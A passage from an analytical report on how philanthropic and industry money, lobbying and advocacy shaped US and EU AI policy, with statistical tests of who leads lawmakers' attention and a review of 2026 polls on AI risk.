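| Fellowship directories | Who worked in which office | What the fellows advised |
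| Meeting registers, such as the European Commission's | Date, participants and subject | Informal contacts, and what anyone said |

One group's public records can sometimes help show who funds another. Build American AI, on whose behalf agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video, does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed, which runs an online tracker of election spending, points out. But its sister organisation, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums and must name its donors. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025 and gave $5 million to Build American AI. Of the $50.3 million, $50 million came from four people, the founders Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Brockman's wife. Everyone else gave about $300,000, so even if all of that went to Build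 American AI, the four supplied at least $4.7 million of the $5 million. Build American AI may also have other donors who appear in no public record.

The same method could be tried on Irreplaceable, the protest campaign that reportedly pays $2,000 a week. An investigator would look for the campaign in the tax returns and grant lists of the EA-funded safety group it is linked to.

### From a payment to a changed decision

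Suppose a foundation pays a think tank, and a senator later introduces a bill that the foundation wanted. For the payment to have caused the bill, the think tank must have used the money to do something it would not otherwise have done. That work must then have reached the senator's office and changed what the senator intended, and the bill must reflect that change. Grant records show the payment and the bill is public, but the steps between them usually go undocumented because they consist of conversations and people changing their minds.

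Even the effect of the money on the recipient is uncertain. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the donors and organisations that work on extreme AI risk, Campos and Schiff give the example of an invented researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same research, a grant to Alice may achieve very little, because they might have found her results anyway. Effective altruists use this reasoning to judge their own grants. Anyone who accuses them, or a company, of buying a policy should likewise ask whether the policy would have been adopted without the money.

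Federal rule-making leaves a better record than most lawmaking because an agency must publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a scholar named Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. But in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to protect the rule in court. An investigator who counted citations as influence would therefore overestimate the power of those groups.

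### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the best-known investigation of safety advocates' money, examined Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the foundation's money. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in government. American law allows non-profits to do this.

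By autumn 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees. Open Philanthropy had also given at least $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, for work on AI and biosecurity.

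Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist with ties to effective altruism, sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

The organisations disputed what this meant. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held diverse views. RAND said Alstott's document was confidential because it was unfinished, and that its rules prevented donors from influencing its findings. The Georgetown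 centre said it chose its research and recommendations independently. Several congressional offices said senior staff supervised their fellows.

An Open Philanthropy page partly contradicts the claim about screening. In August 2022 it said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This is evidence that the foundation preferred candidates who shared its interest, but not that applicants had to pass a test.

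The licensing proposal is the clearest case in which to follow the steps from payment to decision.

| Step | What Politico reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Grants to RAND, and money for the first Horizon fellows | How much Open Philanthropy later spent on fellows |
| Effect on the recipient's work | RAND researchers recommended licensing | Whether they would have done so without the grants |
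| Access | Fellows in key offices, and Alstott's proposal in the hands of about 40 staff | What the fellows advised |
| Effect on officials | Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored" his fear of AI | What he would have thought without it |
| Decision | Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing | Whether any part of their plan came from the network |

Access is well documented here, but its effect is unclear. Romney's word suggests that he was already afraid. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license developers, so Blumenthal could have got the idea without the network. Congress did not enact the plan.

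The passages that Politico quotes from Alstott's email don't show him doubting the danger. His request for secrecy might fit someone hiding his influence, but it also fits RAND's explanation. The email is good evidence for the preparation account because Alstott had a proposal ready and was promoting it.

The strongest objection in the article concerns disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought using Horizon masked the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had specific policy interests. Both concerns are good reasons for stricter rules, whether or not any fellow changed a senator's mind, and they apply equally to fellows with other backers. Levine and Zwetsloot noted that other groups,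 such as TechCongress, also fund technology fellows in Congress.

Politico made a similar claim about Britain, that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated the government's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The Washington article does not name those researchers or give any sums, so its evidence for this claim is much weaker than its evidence about Congress.

### How donors shaped the field of AI safety

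Money may have influenced policy less through individual senators than by producing a group of people who share the same worries. Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying this in spring 2022. They listed the research, fellowships, community groups and institutions that AI safety funders were paying for, described what that money had produced, and read the field's founding texts.

Ahmed and colleagues found a set of closely connected communities with four main activities. Online forums and career advisers such as the non-profit 80,000 Hours recruited people and directed them to jobs. Forecasters predicted how quickly AI would improve. Researchers worked on controlling advanced systems. Prize competitions, some worth as much as $1 million in total, attracted outsiders and were increasingly part of academic computer science conferences. A growing number of people in the field had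 no connection with effective altruism, but Ahmed argues that they still had to pass through institutions it had shaped.

The researchers call this an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This helps explain why safety advocates so often use the same arguments and examples without anyone telling them to. It also means their agreement is not independent confirmation of the danger. But people who join a community because its arguments convince them are sincere, so the study gives little support to the invention account.

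Because the researchers looked at what funders paid for, they were bound to find activities that depended on funding. They deliberately excluded other communities, including AI ethics, so their study can't show whether the one they studied is unusually uniform. Many academic fields have a few dominant funders, shared assumptions and established routes to a job.

Campos and Schiff report that the organisation that became MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at any mental task. It turned its attention to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system could cause enormous harm. People who had wanted to build the technology sooner had little obvious reason to invent an argument against it, especially when few donors cared about the subject. The change is fairly good evidence that MIRI's founders were sincere,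 but it isn't evidence about the motives of people who joined after the field had more money.

Open Philanthropy started its programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023, making it the field's main funder. Campos and Schiff think the field's reliance on a few rich donors is a weakness. The fraud scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to the movement, showed how exposed the field was. They also warn that friendships between safety donors and AI executives may discourage donors from funding work the companies would find hostile.

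Those links have caused arguments inside the movement. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. According to Campos and Schiff, some safety advocates think the OpenAI grant was harmful because it accelerated AI. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over OpenAI's safety work. Advocates also disagree about whether Anthropic and OpenAI do more good than harm. People who disagree about whether to support the companies or stop them would struggle to carry out a single plan, but smaller groups within the movement could still coordinate.

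### Industry spending and access

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) collected comparable evidence about companies in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Both sets of figures are second-hand and count contacts, not influence. They also group all companies together, although companies may lobby against one another.

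Companies also hire people who know how the government works. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, Cédric O, a former senior official and a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The French case is stronger evidence because it includes a specific request that would have benefited the company.

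The industry's election spending is newer. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Leading the Future would spend $100 million and back candidates from both parties. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group was claiming more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates. But the committee's filings showed contributions of $50.3 million for 2025 and $25 million for the first quarter of 2026, and the $25 million came entirely from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. The remaining $65 million or so may have been pledges, or gifts to the arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

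Transfers between related committees can also inflate the total. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million for 2025, which matches Leading the Future's own $50.3 million plus $500,000 that the investor Ron Conway gave to its affiliate, Think Big. The Citation Needed tracker lists a combined $80.8 million for a longer period, including $5.5 million for Think Big. That $5.5 million appears to be what Think Big reported for late 2025, and $5 million of it came from Leading the Future, so the tracker probably counts that $5 million twice.

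These sums are hard to compare with Open Philanthropy's $330 million, which was spread over about seven years and across research, training and many other things. Safety donors seem to have been unusually strong in think tanks and fellowships, while industry was much stronger in lobbying and official meetings. Someone could therefore conclude that either effective altruists or industry dominated AI policy in 2023, depending on whether they looked only at the Horizon fellows or only at the lobbyists.

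Wei and colleagues tried to learn what this access achieved. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts chose agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

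Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that rules would be too weak or would never come. The researchers supplied the list, so the counts show which items the experts recognised and don't measure how often companies used them. Nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI took part, so companies had no chance to explain themselves. The lead researcher, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy the year before. That link is a reason to check the findings against other evidence, but it doesn't justify rejecting them.

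A former congressional staffer said that, in their experience, giving congressional offices more technical expertise sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This bears on Horizon too, because the critics in Politico's coverage assumed that fellows with safety backers would push senators towards stricter rules. They may have been right, but knowing who pays a fellow's salary is not enough to tell what the fellow advised.

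Companies might capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies on 40 AI policy questions. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and governments supplied more research and legal sources. Wei's experts were largely unconcerned about information overload, which only one of them mentioned. The comment analysis covers only formal submissions, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a comment.

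*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reaches a more critical conclusion. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news stories about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, many of them attempts to influence the narrative about AI. On Wei's definition, this count shows attempts at influence but cannot establish capture, which also requires that the attempts led to a harmful policy. News stories are also a selective record, because journalists are more likely to report a lobbyist's success than a quiet failure.

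### When several groups have the same donor

Critics often support a charge of coordination by showing that the groups in a campaign share a funder. How much this proves depends on how common that funder is. Suppose one donor funds 60% of the groups in a field. If someone picks three groups at random, the chance that at least one has that donor is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

A donor is shared only if at least two of the three groups are linked to it. The table gives the chance of this for donors of different sizes, assuming the three groups are picked independently.

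| Share of groups the donor funds | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 85% | 99.7% | 94% | 61% |

The last row also applies to industry. If companies hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington, at least two of any three chosen at random will usually work for industry, whether or not they have spoken to one another.

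A common donor is weak evidence of a coordinated plan if the donor would probably have turned up anyway. Suppose a plan would certainly have involved the donor, but without a plan there was still a 93.6% chance of finding the donor behind at least one of the three groups. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.936, or about 1.07, so someone who had thought there was a 20% chance of a plan should now think there is a 21% chance. Finding the donor behind all three groups is stronger evidence, because the chance of that without a plan is only 21.6%. The ratio is then 1 divided by 0.216, or about 4.6, and the same person should go from 20% to about 54%.

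That second result depends on choosing the groups at random. But critics choose groups because those groups campaigned together on catastrophic risk, and a donor who cares about that risk will have funded most such groups. If the donor funds 90% of them, the chance that all three have the link without any plan is 0.9³, or 73%. The ratio then falls to 1.4, and the estimate rises only from 20% to about 26%.

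The share in this calculation must also be a share of groups rather than money, because a donor could supply 60% of a field's money through large grants to a tenth of its groups. Campos and Schiff give the total of Open Philanthropy's grants but not its share of the field's money or groups, so their chapter alone doesn't provide a real figure for the table.

Checking for many kinds of link makes it even easier to find one. Politico mentions grants, investments, board seats, a marriage and a former roommate. If an investigator checks ten kinds of connection between two people, and each has an independent 20% chance of existing anyway, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In a small field, where people went to the same universities and worked for the same few employers, most pairs will probably have something in common. The funding and career links that the Stanford Review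 lists in its case against effective altruists also need to be compared with the links that would be expected in such a field anyway.

Evidence that a donor influenced a particular decision is much stronger than evidence of a shared donor. It could be a grant agreement that required several groups to make the same demand on the same day, or an email in which the donor told them what to say. Ties to a donor can predict little by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both had ties to Open Philanthropy, but OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

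### Do companies use fear of extinction to avoid regulation?

Some critics who say that AI companies exploit fear think the companies want strict licensing that smaller rivals could not afford. Others think the companies want less regulation and talk about extinction to distract lawmakers from present harms. The first view implies that companies will lobby for stricter rules and the second that they will lobby against them, so a critic who switches between the two can count either kind of lobbying as confirmation.

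Altman's support for licensing fits the first version. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench the existing giants because few other companies could comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers, who build less dangerous systems. Both could be right about different firms. A rule that applies only to very large models doesn't affect a small company until it tries to build one, when it must meet requirements that the older companies have already met.

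A company can also benefit from a campaign it did not start. Economists illustrate this with American Baptists, who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that advocates with sincere concerns can lead lawmakers to focus only on a new technology's harms, and that industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules in their own favor. On this theory, the advocates need not be dishonest or know the lobbyists.

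There is little evidence, however, that AI companies are seeking such barriers. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the experts doubted it. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because special interests might capture it. Yet the paper concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. This concession carries some weight because it weakens the paper's case.

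AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, recently published a clear statement of the second version. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with the Plaza Hotel meeting of 1953, after which cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead shift attention from present harms to potential catastrophes. He notes that executives such as Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them observed it.

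He also points to a change in the risks officials discussed. Neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May 2023 statement on extinction, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

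This order of events fits his account, but ChatGPT also came out between the older documents and the speech, and its success could explain the change instead. Kayser-Bril attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, and their companies may have found it useful, but other people wrote it and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised it. Politico reports that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million.

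The broken moratorium is also weak evidence. A company that wanted everyone to stop might refuse to stop alone, because its rivals would carry on and nobody would be safer. An executive who accelerated while calling for a pause deserves some suspicion, but the pause's failure does not show that every signatory was pretending.

Wei's interviews are a better test because they describe what companies were telling officials in early 2024. The experts reported that companies warned of losing a race with China, claimed AI was too important to the economy to interfere with, and presented safety as an obstacle to innovation. Some executives dismissed outside experts and said the engineers who build AI are not worried about it. With these arguments, companies were playing down the danger. If raising fears of extinction had been the industry's most successful strategy, the experts should have heard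 companies do it much more often.

The interviews contain another explanation for the weakening of the AI Act, one that does not depend on fear. Experts described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. In Europe, lobbyists appealed to governments' wish to protect local companies.

Some of the interviews support Kayser-Bril. One expert said that companies hold workshops for policymakers that frame which harms matter, and another complained that companies steer attention away from surveillance and military uses. Several thought voluntary commitments let companies set the terms of later regulation. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is reasonable evidence that companies try to direct lawmakers' attention and prefer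 voluntary rules, but the evidence that they use warnings about extinction to do so is much weaker.

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives, who proclaim a danger, with cigarette companies, which denied one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses the same history against opponents of regulation. It argues that people who demand more evidence before governments act are repeating the tobacco industry's method, and that some of them have industry ties they do not make obvious. If that is right, parts of the AI industry have been asking for more research all along, contrary to Kayser-Bril's claim. The tobacco comparison can be used against both those who proclaim the danger and those who doubt it, so it proves little about either. Kayser-Bril offers no equivalent of the tobacco companies' internal papers, and he thinks executives more likely noticed the power of the story than agreed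 on it in secret.

People who believe the companies' fears are sincere reply that firms limit what employees can say about them and make real sacrifices because of them. If talk of extinction brought in money and favourable laws, a company would have good reason to let its staff spread it. An internal rule that stopped researchers from discussing catastrophic risk in public, or a departure agreement that threatened former employees who did so, would therefore count against the company-strategy account.

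But a company can have other motives for restraint, so an investigator would need to see what the rule covers and how managers apply it. If managers approve speeches about future superintelligence but block details of last month's accident, that favours the company-strategy account. If they discourage both, the fear is hard to explain as marketing.

Delaying a product is expensive, but a company may delay because the product doesn't work and then describe the decision as caution. Support for a binding rule that would have stopped the company's own next release would be better evidence of real caution, especially if its lobbyists also supported the rule in private meetings. Dated notes of those meetings would be stronger evidence than public statements.

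Evidence of motive may also differ within one company. One of Wei's experts thought that some people in industry sincerely support regulation, but that more self-interested colleagues can co-opt their position, deliberately or by accident. Investigators who obtain internal papers should therefore read safety researchers' messages separately from lobbyists' messages, because lobbyists could turn a researcher's sincere warning into a sales argument.

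## Measuring who leads lawmakers' attention

Records of grants, lobbyists and meetings show who was trying to get lawmakers' attention, but not whose concerns lawmakers took up. Political scientists have tried to measure this by counting messages. If members of Congress regularly talk more about AI just after the public does, and not the other way around, the public may be leading. Researchers could apply the same method to safety advocates, AI companies or opponents of regulation. The closest study of AI compares Congress only with the public and the press.

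### The time-series test

Let L(t) be the number of messages about AI that members of Congress post in week t, and P(t) the number that the public posts. A researcher first predicts lawmakers' messages from their own previous two weeks, and then adds the public's previous two weeks:

L(t) = a + b₁L(t−1) + b₂L(t−2) + error

L(t) = a + b₁L(t−1) + b₂L(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + error

Both equations include lawmakers' own past because attention persists. A Congress that talked a lot about AI last week will probably do so again this week, whatever the public says. If the second equation predicts significantly better than the first, statisticians say that the public's messages "Granger-cause" lawmakers' messages, a term named after the economist Clive Granger. The researcher then reverses the roles to see whether lawmakers' messages help predict the public's.

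Suppose the researcher has 105 weeks of data, and the squared errors total 500 with the first equation and 450 with the second. Some improvement is inevitable, because the second equation has two more coefficients to adjust. The usual test divides the improvement per added coefficient (50/2 = 25) by the remaining error per degree of freedom (450/100 = 4.5, where 100 is 105 weeks minus five coefficients), which gives about 5.6. If the public's messages were irrelevant, a result above 3.1 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the researcher would conclude that the messages help predict lawmakers' attention.

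But the same event can move both series. For example, the public might react to an accident in the week it happens, and lawmakers might react a week later, once their staff have looked into it, without either group paying any attention to the other.

| Week | Severity of accident | Public messages | Lawmakers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
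| 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

From week 2 onwards, lawmakers always send one-fifth as many messages as the public sent the week before, so the public's messages predict theirs perfectly. Lawmakers' own past messages are a poor predictor, since weeks with two messages are followed by weeks with two, eight and four. A researcher who did not know about the accidents would wrongly conclude that lawmakers were responding to the public.

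Anticipation can mislead in a similar way. If a committee schedules a hearing on AI, campaigners will publish their arguments beforehand. Their messages will then predict a burst of messages from lawmakers that the hearing would have produced anyway. The test can also miss real influence, because counts of public messages leave out private contact, such as a phone call to a senator's aide.

### AI messages from 2017 to 2019

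Schiff applied methods of this kind to AI. He collected texts dated from January 2017 to December 2019: 4,895,518 public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then used keyword lists to identify which messages used the frames of ethics, innovation and competition. A message could use more than one frame or none.

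About 19% of the public messages mentioned innovation, 5% ethics and 4% competition. Members of Congress divided their attention more evenly, with 28% for innovation, 28% for ethics and 13% for competition.

His first models, called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), account for each series' own trend and persistence, then compare two groups in the same week. The table shows how many more messages Congress posted in a week when public messages were one standard deviation higher, a typical-sized rise. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

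| Subject | Extra congressional messages per week | Increase over the average week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a typical-sized rise in congressional messages was associated with only 2.4% more public messages about AI. The relationship between the press and Congress was more mutual. A rise in *Times* coverage was associated with 13.1% more congressional messages, and a rise in congressional messages with 8.5% more coverage.

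The percentages for Congress are rough because they are based on an average of 6.66 congressional messages a week, while 1,477 messages over three years would average about 9.5. With the higher average, the increase for AI in general would be about 16% rather than 22%.

Because the ARIMA models compare messages from the same week, they can't show whose attention rose first. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression (VAR), which estimates equations like the ones above for several groups at once, in this case the public, Congress and the *Times*, with two weeks of past values for each. Surges in public messages predicted later congressional messages, but not the reverse. The public's messages accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The *Times* had a smaller estimated effect on Congress, with a margin of error that included zero.

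The VAR models gave the same pattern across subjects. The public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. But the contrast between innovation and ethics is weaker than it sounds, because the p-values in the table imply margins of error of roughly ±0.37 messages for innovation and ±0.35 for ethics, so the two ranges overlap heavily. The study found no clear public influence on ethics, but it did not rule one out.

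The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics nevertheless rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than these members of the public probably drove most of the change in Congress. Academics, campaign groups or particular scandals could have done so, but the study did not measure them.

People who use the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public. Schiff thinks this probably explains their interest in innovation, and many of them may work in the industry. He warns against reading the results as proof of causation, since the models leave out elections and focusing events. He still finds it plausible that little besides the press and the public brought AI to lawmakers' attention. That seems doubtful, because lobbyists and think tanks also brief lawmakers directly.

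The study's data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the frames it measured did not include safety. It therefore can't show whether safety advocates led lawmakers in 2023 or 2026.

### Congress and the public on other issues

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) asked the same question about politics in general. It analyzed 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, and compared them with tweets from about 25,000 randomly selected American users, 10,000 users who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party, identified by which members of Congress they followed. It also included 36 large media outlets to account for the influence of the press.

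Software sorted the messages into 100 topics, from which the researchers drew 46 political issues, such as gun violence and the minimum wage. The 46 did not include AI. The researchers then estimated a VAR model with seven days of past values, because daily data can reveal quicker reactions than Schiff's weekly data. The table shows what the model predicts if a group that has been ignoring an issue gives it 10% of its attention for one day. Each figure is the extra attention a party in Congress then gives the issue, in percentage points summed over the next 15 days.

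| Group whose attention rises | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | 3 | 2 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | 3 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Lawmakers responded most to their own party's supporters and least to the general public, but they still followed the public much more than they led it. When members of Congress raised their attention by the same amount, Republican supporters' attention rose by only about 0.75 points in response to Democrats and 1.25 points in response to Republicans. Media outlets led lawmakers more than they followed them.

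Barberá and colleagues found little sign that Congress follows the general public, but Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI. The results may be compatible, because people who post about AI with a hashtag resemble an attentive minority more than a random sample of Americans. If so, an organisation that wants Congress to act on AI would do better to persuade one party's active supporters than to raise everyone's concern slightly. Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden causes, and that disasters and other shocks can change everyone's attention at once.

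Tweets seem to be a fair measure of what politicians talk about. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, a similar study, cites research that found close agreement between the issues politicians raise in parliament, in the media and on Twitter. But talking about an issue commits a lawmaker to little, and neither study measured votes or bills.

### Whether warnings change opinion

Experiments avoid the problem of common events because researchers decide who sees which message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. According to the University of Zurich, people remained aware of present threats even when they were shown apocalyptic warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer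 sympathetic to safety advocates, reproduces Hoes's summary. She wrote that, across 10,800 participants, people consistently prioritised bias, misinformation and job loss over "sci-fi doom". That phrase suggests that she did not want to help the advocates, which makes a finding in their favour more credible.

The finding counts against one version of the distraction argument, in which frightened citizens stop caring about present harms. It doesn't test the claim, made by critics such as Kayser-Bril, that executives distract lawmakers. Survey respondents can say they are very worried about everything at once, but a Senate committee has limited time, and a morning spent on rogue AI is unavailable for biased hiring software. To test the claim about lawmakers, researchers would have to measure how officials divide their time and how newspapers divide their space.

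Campaigners have also tested which warnings work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed messages about different AI risks to 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced.

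They found a similar pattern in search data. The 2023 statement on extinction and the summit at Bletchley Park received wide coverage, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to mobilise the public. They fear extinction but advise campaigners to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks generally. A critic could fairly say they are using one worry to win policies aimed at another. The paper is evidence of a prior agenda in Kingdon's sense, since the remedy came before the choice of problem to present. It is not evidence for the invention account, because the researchers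 say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. The result also makes extinction a strange danger to invent for political gain, at least in 2025, when other warnings worked better.

### Polls before and after September 2026

The message test predates the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so its results may be out of date. Ideally, we would find out what changed by comparing answers to the same question before and after those events, but most available polls used different questions.

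Public unease about AI began well before the attack. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democratic candidates were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. In March, Gallup found that most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. By June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described growing discomfort about AI's effects on jobs, energy bills and society.

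The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds the three groups together to get the 63% in its headline. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%. Respondents favoured pausing AI development over continuing it by 48% to 31%.

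Later polls also found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

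*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of Americans thought so. Because the polls covered different populations, the 14-point difference doesn't show that opinion shifted by that much in three weeks.

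Belief in the danger may have changed little. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that a steady share of people in various polls, around 60%, were concerned about losing control of AI. In September 2026, 63% of respondents to the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 64% of respondents to David Shor's poll thought a threat to humanity's survival was at least somewhat likely. These questions also differ, but the results don't suggest a sudden shift in belief.

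The importance people attached to AI changed much faster. In Shor's data, it rose as much in one week after Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year. That year included the attack and its aftermath, so the attack alone seems to have raised it less than it rose in that one week. But Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared in the same period, both events received heavy coverage, and weekly polling can't separate their effects.

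Earlier events provide a rough comparison. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 was also an insider's warning, and years of advocacy followed, but AI remained a low priority for voters in 2025. In July 2026 an incident occurred without a famous resignation, and in September a resignation came soon after an incident. These cases suggest that insiders' warnings have more effect when people can connect them to something that has already happened. Three cases are too few to establish this, especially as AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026.

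Advocacy may have affected lawmakers more than voters. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar before he reacted to the attack. Lawmakers also have their own reasons to take up AI. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes the subject as a route to prominence and reports Casar's view that AI policy will be "a decisive issue" in the 2028 presidential election. An ambitious politician might therefore draw attention to AI before voters ask for it.

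### How AI became a partisan issue

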